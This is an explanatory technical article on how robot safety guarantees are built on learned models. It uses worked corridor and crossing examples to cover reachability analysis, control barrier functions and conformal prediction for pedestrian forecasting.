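# Robot safety guarantees built on learned models: trajectory predictors, vision-language models and latent world models

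## What a robot safety guarantee rests on

A robot safety guarantee is a mathematical statement that a robot will avoid a specified kind of failure as long as certain assumptions about the robot and its surroundings hold. These guarantees come from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how to steer physical systems. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the mathematics back to the 1940s, when Nagumo found the conditions under which a moving system never leaves a given region.

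A robot safety guarantee specifies the conditions under which a particular system will not suffer a particular class of failures. Engineers call these conditions the operational design domain. For an automated car, they may include the type of road, the weather and the time of day. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, say it is a misreading to object, as is common, that such guarantees promise absolute safety, which nobody can deliver.

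For a long time, engineers wrote every part of such a guarantee by hand. That is feasible for keeping two aircraft apart in open sky, but much less so for a robot in a home. For example, Bajcsy's *Towards Open World Robot Safety* says a home robot should never cross caution tape and should handle objects gently enough that nothing breaks or spills. Nobody has a usable formula for a spill. Since about 2020, researchers have therefore used neural networks, programs that learn their behaviour from examples, for the parts that engineers cannot write.

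### Four ingredients and a corridor

The engineer supplies four things. The state is a list of numbers that is enough to predict what happens next. The dynamics are the rule that turns the current state and the robot's action into the next state. The failure set contains the states that already count as failures. The disturbance bounds are limits on everything else that affects the motion, such as wind, worn motors or other people. Hsu and colleagues also count modelling error as a disturbance, so any error in the dynamics must fall within those bounds.

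A delivery robot rolls down a corridor at 2 m/s towards a parked trolley. Its state is its speed and its gap to the trolley. Under its dynamics, the gap shrinks at the robot's speed, and the brakes can reduce that speed by at most 2 m/s every second. The failure set is every state with a gap below zero. At full braking, the robot stops after one second at an average speed of 1 m/s, so it needs 1 m to stop.

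A slippery floor that halves the braking to 1 m/s² doubles the stopping distance to 2 m. If the floor is normal but the trolley is replaced by a person walking towards the robot at 1.5 m/s, the person covers 1.5 m during the one second of braking, so the robot needs 2.5 m. The failure set here is contact while the robot is still rolling, so it excludes someone bumping into a stationary robot. The engineer does not have to know what the person will do, because it is enough to bound the disturbance by assuming that nobody in this corridor approaches faster than 1.5 m/s. If a running child exceeds that speed, the guarantee no longer holds.

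### The unsafe set and how to compute it

A robot that is 0.8 m from the trolley and still moving at 2 m/s has not hit anything yet, but it will. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) treats this as the field's basic problem, describing present actions that seem to violate nothing but lead to states from which no action avoids disaster. The unsafe set consists of all such states and the failure set itself. In *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control*, Hess, Piscol and colleagues (2026) draw the unsafe set for a vehicle that can brake at 5 m/s² as a region in the plane of positions and speeds.

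Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a method that computes the unsafe set by solving an optimal control problem. Its result is the safety value function V, which is negative exactly on the unsafe set. For a robot that acts in discrete time steps, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, write it as the safety Bellman equation:

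V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) }

Here s is the state, a is an action, and f(s, a) is the next state. The margin ℓ(s) is negative exactly when s is in the failure set; in the corridor, it is the gap. The maximum over a is the value of the next state if the robot chooses the best action. We take the minimum of that value and the current margin because a collision now or later makes the episode unsafe. V(s) is therefore the smallest margin the robot will ever have if it acts optimally from s onward.

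The equation can easily be worked by hand in half-second steps. From a gap of 0.8 m at 2 m/s, full braking brings the robot to a gap of 0.05 m at 1 m/s, and then to rest at a gap of −0.2 m. Working backwards, the final state has value −0.2, the middle state min{0.05, −0.2} = −0.2, and the starting state min{0.8, −0.2} = −0.2. Full braking gives the maximum because weaker braking would give lower values. The starting state is therefore in the unsafe set, although its margin is still 0.8 m. Starting from 1.5 m at the same speed gives +0.5. In general, V equals the gap minus the stopping distance, so on the slippery floor the state at 1.5 m and 2 m/s has value −0.5.

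The backup policy takes the action that attains the maximum in each state, which here is full braking. A safety filter uses V to switch between this policy and the task policy, the controller meant to do the robot's job. The task policy runs while V is positive, and the backup policy takes over when V reaches zero. Hsu and colleagues show that a perfect filter overrides only those actions that would take the robot out of the largest possible safe set, which is everything outside the unsafe set. Smaller safe sets are easy to find but often useless. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a robot that never moves, and recall early automated cars that took the off-ramp after failing to find a safe moment to merge.

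*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) treats the calculation as a game in which one player chooses the robot's actions and an opponent chooses the disturbances. The opponent may respond to each action at once, because the guarantee has to cover the worst disturbance within the bounds for whatever the robot does. This does not assume that real disturbances, such as wind, react to the robot. In the equation, the maximum over actions is followed by a minimum over disturbances. If a person may approach at up to 1.5 m/s, V for a robot moving at 2 m/s becomes the gap minus 2.5 m.

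The classical method solves the equation on a grid of states, and Bansal and colleagues report that the computation it requires grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With a hundred grid values per variable, the corridor robot, which has two state variables, needs 10,000 grid points, and a robot with six needs a trillion. Researchers therefore train neural networks to approximate V, but the proof does not hold for the approximation. Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this in *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, where they call their learned value function an "uncertified certificate" and test by experiment how well it keeps a car on its track.

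Their experiments also measure how a filter performs when it assumes the wrong friction. The value function covers an eight-variable car model and takes the friction coefficient as an input, so the team could deliberately give it a wrong value. They ran 30 simulations for each pair of true and assumed friction. The car always stayed on the track when the two matched, and an error of about 0.10 did no harm. At a true friction of 0.92, assuming a value 0.20 too low led to violations in 40% of runs, and assuming one 0.20 too high led to violations in 43%. With an error of 0.30 in either direction, about 90% of runs failed. On a surface with friction 0.72, overestimating friction was much worse than underestimating it. The car failed in 73% of runs when the filter assumed 0.92, compared with 17% when it assumed 0.52.

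Sahin and colleagues explain that underestimating grip can also be unsafe, because conservative commands computed for low grip can push a car with more grip off the track. In the corridor example, only overestimating grip causes a collision. A filter that assumes the floor is dry waits until the gap is 1 m to brake, but the robot can only slow at 1 m/s², so it hits the trolley at about 1.4 m/s. Sahin's team also tested its filter on a full-scale car, with a professional driver told to try to leave the track. The car stayed on the track in every session, but the sessions covered assumed frictions from 0.80 to 1.00 on a surface with a friction of 0.92, all within the range that the simulations had already found harmless.

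### Control barrier functions

A filter that waits until V reaches zero and then brakes fully is safe but rough. Control barrier functions are the usual alternative. The engineer supplies a function h of the state that is non-negative on a safe set, and the filter limits how fast h may fall. Ames and colleagues state the condition as follows, with u for the action and ḣ for the rate at which h changes:

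for every state x there is an action u with ḣ(x, u) ≥ −κ(h(x))

The function κ is strictly increasing, with κ(0) = 0. Deep inside the safe set, h is large, so the condition lets the robot approach the edge quickly. At the edge, h is zero, so h may no longer fall and the robot cannot cross. Ames and colleagues prove that any sufficiently smooth controller that obeys the condition keeps the robot in the set, provided the gradient of h does not vanish on the edge. If noise pushes the robot out, the controller draws it back.

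Many actions may satisfy the condition, and the filter picks the one nearest to what the task policy wanted. It solves a small optimisation at each control step:

minimise ‖u − u_task‖² over u, subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −κ(h(x))

For most robots the dynamics are linear in the action, which makes this a quadratic program that a computer can solve while the robot moves. In the corridor, let h be the gap minus the stopping distance and κ(h) be h per second. Suppose the task policy's actions would hold the speed at 2 m/s. At a gap of 3 m, the condition permits that speed but rules out speeding up. At 1.5 m, it requires braking at 1.5 m/s² or more, so the filter applies exactly 1.5 m/s². At 1 m, it requires the full 2 m/s². The robot slows gradually, whereas the switching filter would have let it continue at full speed until the last metre.

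The example works because its h is the safety value function described earlier, but that function is usually unavailable. Hess and colleagues note that valid barrier functions are hard to construct for complicated dynamics or when the motors have limits, that hand-made ones tend to be overcautious, and that the standard condition does not account for disturbances.

### Four meanings of "guarantee"

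The arguments so far have all been worst-case. When a system uses learned models, "guarantee" can refer to a weaker statement, and papers do not always make clear which kind they prove.

| Meaning | What holds | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | No failure at any time, for every disturbance within the bounds | Correct state, dynamics, failure set and bounds |
| Probability per episode | A whole run passes without failure with probability at least 1 − δ | A distribution of runs, known or sampled |
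| Probability averaged over calibration draws | An error bound holds for a new case with probability at least 1 − α, averaged over the data sets one might have collected | Exchangeability |
| Long-run average | Over many time steps the share of broken error bounds approaches α | Seeing the true outcome after each step |

Hsu and colleagues consider a probabilistic guarantee per episode adequate for a robot vacuum cleaner, where an occasional bump is tolerable. They are more sceptical about driving, because any allowed failure probability δ above zero means catastrophic failures may happen even when every assumption is true, and because a statistical assessment easily misses rare events, which are often the dangerous ones. Some authors state the probability per time step, and these small risks add up over an episode.

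### Split conformal prediction

A network that forecasts where pedestrians will walk comes with no bound on its errors, but conformal prediction can derive one from a record of its past errors. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and Yu, 2024) surveys the method's use in systems with learned parts and recommends it as practical because it scales to complex systems and newcomers can understand it.

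The most widely used version is split conformal prediction, which keeps the calibration data separate from the training data. Suppose the network forecasts how far a person will advance towards the robot in the next second. A team records 99 new cases and sorts the forecast errors from smallest to largest. For a risk α of 5%, *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) gives the rank of the error to use as (99 + 1) × 0.95 = 95, rounded up where necessary. If the 95th smallest error is 0.5 m and the network now forecasts an advance of 1 m, the robot allows for 1.5 m, adds 1 m for its own braking, and needs a margin of 2.5 m. The earlier 2.5 m margin covered everyone who walks no faster than 1.5 m/s, whereas this one covers about 95 cases in 100, without assuming a maximum walking speed, if the people resemble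 those in the record.

This works because, if nothing distinguishes the new case from the 99 old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. It therefore falls among the lowest 95 with probability 95%. The argument does not require knowing how the network works or how its errors are distributed, though a poor network produces a large bound. *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control* (2025) gives the minimum number of old errors needed for a risk of α as (1 − α)/α, which is 19 for a 5% risk.

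The assumption that nothing distinguishes the new case from the calibration cases is called exchangeability. It means that shuffling all the cases together would not change their joint probability. A team that records people on quiet afternoons for calibration and then runs the robot during a fire drill violates this assumption. This is called distribution shift, and the 95% guarantee does not cover the fire drill.

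Even when exchangeability holds, the 95% is an average over calibration sets, and a robot has only one. Angelopoulos and Bates give the distribution of the true coverage for a single fixed set, which for 99 errors and 5% risk is Beta(95, 5). Its mean is 95%, but about 44% of calibration sets give lower coverage, and roughly one in ten gives less than 92%. An engineer who wants a guarantee for the one set available can choose a higher rank. By the same formula, the 98th smallest error covers at least 95% of new cases for about 96% of calibration sets. *Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control* (2026) uses this stronger kind of guarantee because its controller runs with one fixed data set. It relies on a simpler and looser inequality, which requires 600 errors for 95% coverage with 95% confidence.

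The figure is an average over situations as well. If 5% of the robot's runs take place on wet floors, the bound can fail on every one of them and still hold 95% of the time overall. Ideally, the bound would hold at the chosen rate for each specific input, but with finite data only a trivial bound that includes every possible outcome can guarantee that. As a compromise, *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) divides the inputs into groups and calibrates a separate bound for each. Wet floors then get their own bound, provided there is enough data recorded on them.

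The rank argument also works for whole episodes, which gives the probability per episode in the table. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) scores each run by its worst safety margin. If k of N test runs entered the failure set, the next run fails with probability at most (k + 1)/(N + 1). If none of 99 test runs enters the failure set, this gives a failure probability of at most 1%, again averaged over the test runs one might have drawn. None of these guarantees is a worst-case bound, because a conformal set can contain a new sample with the chosen probability and still be far from the set of everything the system can reach, as *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) points out.

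### Adaptive conformal inference

Exchangeability is a lot to ask of a robot that moves from room to room. Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced, does without it by correcting the bound while the system runs. It replaces the fixed risk α with a working value α_t and updates that value after every step:

α_(t+1) = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

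The term err_t is 1 if the last error exceeded the bound (a miss) and 0 if it did not (a hit), and γ is a step size. A miss lowers α_t, so the next bound comes from a higher rank and is larger. A hit raises α_t slightly and tightens the bound. With α = 0.05 and the step size of 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès used, one miss lowers α_t by 0.00475, which takes 19 hits to undo. A larger γ makes the bound adapt faster but also fluctuate more.

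They tested the method on stock-market volatility. For Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, a fixed bound failed badly, while the adaptive bound's miss rate stayed close to its target. They also proved that, whatever process produces the data, the share of misses after T steps differs from α by at most (max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ)/(Tγ), where α₁ is the starting value.

This guarantee gives a robot limited protection. With the numbers above, the proven limit on the share of misses is still 24% after 1,000 steps and about 7% after 10,000, which is about a quarter of an hour at ten steps per second. The guarantee also doesn't limit when the misses occur. Starting from 0.05, it can take eleven misses in a row before α_t drops below zero and the bound becomes unlimited. Eleven steps last 1.1 seconds, and the corridor robot needs one second to stop, so every step of a stop could be a miss while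 the long-run average stays within its limit.

Some results combine a probability over episodes with a share of time steps. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) prove that, with a chosen probability over episodes, the share of time steps with an excessive prediction error stays below a limit. This limits how often the prediction is badly wrong rather than how often the robot fails.

### Which ingredient each learned model supplies

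Trajectory predictors are networks that forecast where people or vehicles will move over the next few seconds, and they supply the model of how others behave. In the corridor, a forecast for this particular person replaces the blanket limit of 1.5 m/s. The engineer still specifies the robot's own state and dynamics and the failure set.

Vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, supply the failure set. Such a model can recognise that a wet floor sign marks a region to avoid, even if no engineer listed wet floor signs. The mathematics then keeps the robot out of that region, but provides no way to check whether the model identified the right one.

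Vision-language-action models, which turn images and an instruction directly into robot motions, provide none of the four ingredients. They are task policies, so any guarantee has to come from a filter around them.

A world model supplies both the state and the dynamics. Its encoder compresses each observation into a latent, a list of numbers that serves as the state, and a second part predicts how the latent changes with the robot's actions. No number in the latent is labelled "gap" or "spilled", so the margin ℓ must come from elsewhere. Nakamura and colleagues train a classifier for it on observations labelled safe or failed, then solve the safety Bellman equation on the world model's predictions.

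## A learned pedestrian predictor inside a planner with a statistical guarantee

The simplest way to use a learned model is to let a network forecast how people will move and to write everything else by hand. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2023) does this for a car that crosses an intersection among pedestrians. The paper first appeared in 2022, and much of the later work, including its critics' work, uses the method as a baseline.

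The car's planner is a model predictive controller, which computes steering and acceleration for several seconds ahead, carries out only the first step, and plans again from what it observes. The guarantee comes from one constraint in this planner rather than from a separate safety filter. The constraint makes the car keep a certain distance from every forecast position.

### From forecast errors to a safety distance

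The team records pedestrians' trajectories and splits them into a training set and a calibration set. It uses the training set to train a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a memory of earlier steps. The team uses a variant that links the networks of neighbouring pedestrians, so the forecast for one person depends on the others nearby.

The calibration trajectories then show how wrong the forecasts are. From each time t in a trajectory, the network forecasts positions for later times τ. The team compares these with where the pedestrians really went and keeps the error for the worst-forecast person:

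R(τ|t) = max over pedestrians j of ‖Y_j(τ) − Ŷ_j(τ|t)‖

Here Y is the true position and Ŷ the forecast. Each calibration trajectory gives one such error for each pair of t and τ, and split conformal prediction turns the errors for a pair into a radius C(τ|t). Forecasts get worse further ahead, so the radii grow with τ.

The planner may only choose paths that satisfy

‖x(τ) − Ŷ_j(τ|t)‖ ≥ ε + C(τ|t)

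for every pedestrian j and every τ within its planning horizon, where x(τ) is the car's planned position and ε the minimum distance. With ε at 0.5 m and a radius of 0.8 m, the car plans to stay 1.3 m from the forecast position. If the pedestrian then turns up within 0.8 m of the forecast, at least 0.5 m remains between them.

### What the theorem promises

For a chosen risk δ and a run of T steps, Lindemann and colleagues prove that the car keeps the minimum distance throughout the run with probability at least 1 − δ. The theorem makes three assumptions:

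- The pedestrians in the new run come from the same distribution as the recorded ones.
- The car's actions do not change how the pedestrians walk.
- The planner finds a path that satisfies its constraints at every step.

The proof also assumes that the model of the car's own motion is exact. The probability applies to a whole run. Like any split conformal bound of this kind, it is an average over the calibration sets that could have been collected.

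The proof uses only the one-step radii. The car carries out the first step of each plan, so its position at time t + 1 satisfies the constraint against the forecast made at time t. If all T one-step forecasts stay within their radii, the car is never too close to anyone. In practice, the radii for later steps stop the planner from driving into a spot where the next step has no solution. Reachability analysis would compute the states from which this can happen, but the theorem instead assumes that the car never enters one.

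### The price of covering every step

A run fails if any one of its T forecasts misses. Let each forecast miss with probability at most α. Boole's inequality, also called the union bound, then gives

P(at least one miss in T steps) ≤ α + α + … + α = Tα

This holds however the misses depend on one another. To keep the total risk at δ, the team calibrates every step at α = δ/T. A total risk of 5% over 20 steps leaves 0.25% per step. Calibration needs at least (1 − α)/α = T/δ − 1 trajectories, which is 399 in this case. With exactly 399, the radius is the largest error in the whole set. The minimum rises to 1,199 trajectories for 60 steps at the same risk, and to 1,999 for 20 steps at a risk of 1%.

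The sum on the right treats the misses as if no two fell in the same run. Real misses cluster, because the forecast will probably miss for several steps in a row when a person suddenly turns round, so the sum overestimates the chance that a run contains a miss. In a first experiment, Lindemann and colleagues simulated a scene with three pedestrians and calibrated on 2,000 trajectories for a 5% risk over 20 steps. Of 500 test trajectories, 498 (99.6%) stayed within all their radii, while the theorem guaranteed at least 95%. The planner therefore kept larger distances than a 5% risk requires.

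Dividing the risk unevenly among the steps can allow smaller radii where the path is crowded. *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) proves the bound for a different confidence level at each step and lets the planner choose the levels along the path. In a 20-step run, for example, five crowded steps could have a risk of 0.7% each and the other fifteen 0.1% each, again 5% in total. However, a step at 0.1% needs at least 999 calibration trajectories.

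*When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) avoids the sum by using a different score. It divides each error by a scale fixed beforehand for its time step and pedestrian, and keeps only the largest result in the trajectory. A bound on that one number covers all steps at once. For a 5% risk, the minimum number of trajectories falls from 399 to 19, and it stays at 19 however long the run is.

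### The intersection in CARLA

Lindemann and colleagues ran their main experiment in CARLA, a driving simulator. Four pedestrians with random starting points, destinations and speeds cross an intersection while the car drives through it. The team collected 2,600 trajectories and used 1,000 for training, 1,500 for calibration and 100 for testing. Each run lasts 30 seconds, and the planner acts twice a second and looks five seconds ahead. The permitted risk is 5%.

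A run therefore has 60 steps, but the team calibrated for 30 because CARLA produces data only in real time and calibration trajectories were scarce. With 1,500 trajectories, allowing a 5% risk over 60 steps would set the radius to the largest error in the calibration set, while allowing it over 30 steps sets the radius to the second largest. By the union bound, the 30-step calibration guarantees that the risk over the full run is at most 10%.

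The implementation departed from the theorem in two more ways, so the proof does not cover the controller that drove the simulated car. For each look-ahead time, the team used the smallest radius it had found at any starting time, reasoning that the radii were similar. Because the car did not move exactly as the planner's model predicted, the team also added slack variables, which let the planner fall short of the required distance when no path satisfies it.

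The car violated the minimum distance in one of the 100 test runs, which is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true violation rate of up to about 4.7%. Of the one-step forecasts, 99.985% stayed within their radii, compared with the 99.83% that the calibration guarantees. The test trajectories came from the same collection as the calibration trajectories, so the experiment did not test what happens when pedestrians respond to a new way of driving.

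### What a bad predictor costs

The theorem does not require the network to be accurate, because the rank argument behind split conformal prediction holds for any forecasting rule that the team fixes before looking at the calibration data.

If the predictor forecasts that everyone stands still, its error is the distance each person walks, which for nearly everyone is up to, say, 2 m after one second and 10 m after five. The guarantee would hold with the same probability as before, but the car would have to plan to stay about 10 m from where each pedestrian stood five seconds earlier. No such path exists at a busy intersection, so the third assumption fails and the theorem no longer provides any guarantee.

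Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. It also appeared in CARLA, where the planner could not plan all 30 seconds at once because the radii toward the end were too large. Replanning helps because each new forecast starts from fresh observations. In the three-pedestrian scene, it reduced the average cost of a run, which measures how much the car drives, from 414 to 367.

Average accuracy is also the wrong thing to optimise here. With a 0.25% chance of error allowed at each step, the radius has to cover all but the largest one in 400 prediction errors. A predictor that is very accurate for most people but badly wrong for a few therefore leaves the planner less room than a mediocre predictor without such failures.

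### Pedestrians react to the car

The second assumption has drawn the most criticism. Lindemann and colleagues argue that it holds approximately when a car drives cautiously enough not to change how people behave, and they acknowledge that it fails when a robot gets too close to a pedestrian. But the calibration itself changes how the car drives. Small radii let the car take a more direct path, and people who meet a more assertive car behave differently from those in the recordings.

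Consider a car that passes a person at a crossing. It starts with a generous radius of 2 m, and 95% of pedestrians then stay within 0.8 m of their forecast. The planner adopts 0.8 m as its new radius and passes closer. People step aside when a car comes closer, which the network did not foresee, so the errors grow. Suppose that every 10 cm taken off the radius adds 5 cm to the error that covers 95% of pedestrians:

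radius needed = 1.8 m − 0.5 × radius used

When the planner uses a radius of 0.8 m, the 95% guarantee does not hold, because it requires 1.4 m. The team recalibrates and adopts 1.4 m. The car now keeps further away, people step aside less, and calibrating on the new data gives 1.1 m. That is too small again, because the guarantee requires 1.25 m when the planner uses 1.1 m. Each calibration is correct only for the plan under which the team collected the data, and adopting the new radius changes that plan.

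Adaptive conformal inference can adapt to such changes without modeling them, but its guarantee applies to the long run. *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (Sheng, Yu and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines its safety target as an average over an infinitely long run, which does not limit the risk of any single crossing.

### Adding an allowance for the next plan

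Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, keep a guarantee for each new plan by limiting how much it can change people's behaviour. They work in episodes. In each one they carry out the current plan many times and compute q, the radius that would have covered the errors under that plan. The next radius has to cover q plus the furthest that people's paths can move because of the change of plan:

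r_next ≥ q + β × (change of plan)

The constant β is the maximum distance, in metres, that a pedestrian's path can shift per unit of change in the car's controls. The method is adversarially robust conformal prediction, which makes a bound large enough to hold under any shift of the new case up to a stated size.

The formula is still circular, since the next plan depends on the next radius. A second constant limits how much the plan changes per metre of radius. Multiplied by β, it gives a single number κ, and the condition becomes r_next ≥ q + κ|r_next − r|, where r is the current radius. For κ below 1, the smallest solution is

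r_next = (q + κr)/(1 + κ) if q ≤ r

r_next = (q − κr)/(1 − κ) if q > r

At the crossing, changing the radius by 10 cm changes the errors by 5 cm, so the true κ is 0.5. Suppose the team knows only that κ is at most 0.6. Starting from r = 2 m and q = 0.8 m, the rule gives a new radius of (0.8 + 1.2)/1.6 = 1.25 m, and the planner then needs a radius of 1.175 m. The table compares this with recalibrating and adopting the result directly.

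| Episode | Direct recalibration: used | needed | With allowance, κ = 0.6: used | needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 m | 0.80 m | 2.00 m | 0.80 m |
| 1 | 0.80 m | 1.40 m | 1.25 m | 1.18 m |
| 2 | 1.40 m | 1.10 m | 1.20 m | 1.20 m |
| 3 | 1.10 m | 1.25 m | 1.20 m | 1.20 m |

Both columns approach 1.2 m, but direct recalibration first gives radii that are too small. Protection against this depends entirely on κ. If the team had believed that κ was 0.2, the first update would have given a radius of 1.0 m, but the planner needs 1.3 m at that point.

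Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues prove that, with a chosen confidence over the calibration data, each new plan is safe with probability at least 1 − α if the planner finds a solution. They also prove that the radius converges, apart from sampling error, if a stable radius exists and κ is below 1/3. Besides the constants, the method needs a first radius that is already safe, and it needs fresh data in every episode (at least 600 trajectories for a 5% risk at 95% confidence). The confidence applies to one update at a time, so a team that wants 20 updates to all be valid must set a much higher confidence for each.

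The constants are hard to obtain because β describes how strongly pedestrians react to the car, and the value given by the proven formula compounds over the run. Take a five-second run with steps of 0.1 s, and suppose that moving the car by 1 m changes a pedestrian's speed by at most 0.1 m/s. The formula then gives a β of 2.5 m per 1 m/s change in the car's speed. To keep κ below 1, the planner must change the car's speed by less than 0.4 m/s for each metre of radius. The team suggests estimating β from data instead, but the guarantee then depends on the accuracy of that estimate.

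Its first simulation had one car, one pedestrian whom the car repels, and a predictor designed to ignore the repulsion. The target coverage, meaning the share of runs in which the pedestrian stayed within the radius, was 90%, and each episode had 1,000 runs. With the allowance, the radius shrank and settled near 0.78 m, and coverage remained at the target throughout. With direct recalibration, coverage fell to almost zero in the early episodes before it recovered. With a single calibration, the radius was about 0.54 m and there was almost no coverage.

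The second simulation, in which one quadcopter flew among five others, is weaker evidence of safety. The radius shrank from 8 m to about 1 m without collisions, but the rules without an allowance also led to no collisions, because the other quadcopters had learned to avoid all the aircraft around them. The team used a κ of 0.6, which is outside the range of its convergence theorem, but the radius still settled.

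The same circular dependence can arise without any people. In *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026) construct an example in which a conformal margin causes the failure it should prevent. A state x must stay at or above zero. The controller's model predicts that an action u raises x at the rate u, but the action actually lowers x at the rate (1 + x)u, so the model's error is (2 + x) times the size of the action. They calibrate a margin r under a harmless policy that never leaves the safe set. A control barrier function with that margin requires an action of at least r at the edge of the set, where x is zero. The true error is then at least 2r, and x falls below zero. A larger margin makes x fall faster, because the controller takes a larger action and the error grows with it. The example is extreme because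 the model predicts the opposite of the action's true effect, but the calibration data under the first policy showed no violation.

### Recalibrating until nothing changes

Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, recalibrate repeatedly to look for the point at which the radius and people's behaviour stop changing each other. In each round, they collect trajectories under the current planner, compute new radii, and drive with them, which produces a new distribution of trajectories. The method needs no numerical bound on people's reactions, but its proof assumes that the reactions are weak enough.

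Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the rounds converge to a single fixed point if L_CP × L_MPC < 1, because every round then brings any two starting points closer together. L_CP limits how much the radius changes when the distribution of trajectories shifts, and L_MPC limits how much the distribution shifts when the radius changes. Shifts are measured by the Wasserstein distance, the average distance the trajectories would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Binny and Dixit argue that L_CP is at most 1 under mild conditions. L_MPC depends partly on how other people respond, and there is no general reason for it to be small.

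The crossing meets the condition, since 10 cm of radius moves the errors by only 5 cm. If it moved them by 12 cm, each round would overshoot by more than the last. To damp such swings, Binny and Dixit move only part of the way to the new radius:

new radius = (1 − γ) × old radius + γ × calibrated radius

With γ = 0.8, a reaction of 12 cm for every 10 cm would make each deviation 76% as large as the previous one, with the opposite sign, so the rounds would still converge.

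The safety guarantee applies only at the fixed point, so earlier rounds can be unsafe. In simulations with two vehicles, the error bound was allowed to fail in 15% of cases. In the second round it failed in 16.6%, and 6.5% of runs ended in a collision. By the fourth round, the failure rate had fallen to 12.35% and the collision rate to 0.5%. A robot that learns its radius among real people would also go through the early, potentially unsafe rounds.

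The simulations also show that calibrating only once can make the error bound too large or too small. With two vehicles, only one of which used error bounds, the bound was far too large. It failed in 0.3% of cases, and the car reached its goal in only 90.5% of 200 runs, partly because the vehicles blocked each other. Repeated calibration raised the share of runs that reached the goal to 96.5%. With three vehicles that all used error bounds, the bound from a single calibration was much too small and failed in 40.4% of cases, against a target of 10%. Repeated calibration reduced the failure rate to 11.03%, and also retraining the predictor in every round reduced it to 7.1%.

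In the three-vehicle case, however, the radii started to change again when the researchers ran more rounds after meeting their stopping rule. They conclude that the fixed point is unstable when the predictor stays the same, so a small change between two rounds is weak evidence that the system has settled.

Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, draw the same distinction between coverage after every update, convergence to a fixed point and a long-run average. They extend coverage after every update to teams of robots, again with a known bound on how much an update can change the errors. Each mission supplies one score, so the errors of robots within a mission can depend on one another. The requirement can also allow for a few failures. For example, it can be that at least four of five robots track a target accurately throughout.

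### Generating data for changed surroundings

Pedestrians also behave differently in denser traffic or poor visibility, even if the car drives as before. Rahaman and colleagues address this shift by producing calibration data for the conditions the car meets. They assume that a measurable quantity, such as traffic density, describes how the surroundings have changed, and they call this quantity a nuisance parameter.

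They train a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into realistic samples, to generate forecast errors for a given value of this parameter. During the drive, the car measures the parameter, generates several hundred artificial errors, and computes its radii from them. Because the artificial errors will not match the real ones exactly, the team needs a number r that bounds the distance between the two distributions, and it enlarges the radii accordingly. The experiments use a distance that limits how far any single error may move, and for this distance the underlying score increases by r.

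The theorem guarantees safety for the whole run with probability at least 1 − δ if r is a true bound and the planner always finds a path. The team states that nobody can know r without prior knowledge, and estimates it from a few trajectories recorded in the new conditions, or from the nearest known conditions if there are none.

The simulation puts a car in a two-lane corridor with two other moving agents. Across the ten test environments, the agents' destinations shift sideways in steps of 3 cm, and the nuisance parameter is the agents' average sideways speed. The diffusion model trained on every second environment, so all but one of the unseen environments lay between two it had seen. When the car planned only once for the whole run, the original method from Lindemann's team led to frequent safety violations, and adding artificial data without the enlargement still led to some. With the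 enlargement, the method met the 90% coverage target in all ten environments, and the car was almost always safe. Replanning during the run reduced collisions for the two methods without the enlargement, even where their radii failed to cover the agents' true positions.

Planning took about 42 ms per step without artificial samples and up to half a second with 500 to 1,000 of them. The team considers this fast enough for real-time use, although half a second is longer than the simulated car's 0.125 s time step.

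The method corrects for conditions that the car can observe but does not cause, so it does not resolve the circular dependence at the crossing. Rahaman and colleagues leave shifts caused by the car's own behaviour to future work.

### Falling back when the forecasts look unreliable

A planner can also stop using the forecasts when they no longer seem reliable. In *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles*, Contreras, Shorinwa and Schwager (2024) train ten small networks on the same task. The networks' forecasts tend to be similar for familiar behaviour and to diverge for unfamiliar behaviour, so the planner monitors their variance in the direction where they differ most. They use conformal prediction to set a threshold that this variance exceeds in about 4% of cases of ordinary behaviour. When the variance exceeds the threshold, the planner ignores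 the forecasts and avoids every place the pedestrian could reach at an assumed maximum speed.

The team tested this in a scenario it calls insurance fraud, in which a pedestrian crosses normally for 1.3 seconds and then runs straight at the car. The method from Lindemann's team collided because its radii came from pedestrians who don't behave this way. The planner with the fallback avoided all collisions, and with ordinary pedestrians it got past the person in 60% of runs, as often as the Lindemann method did. A planner that always assumed the worst case also never collided, but it consistently failed to reach its goal.

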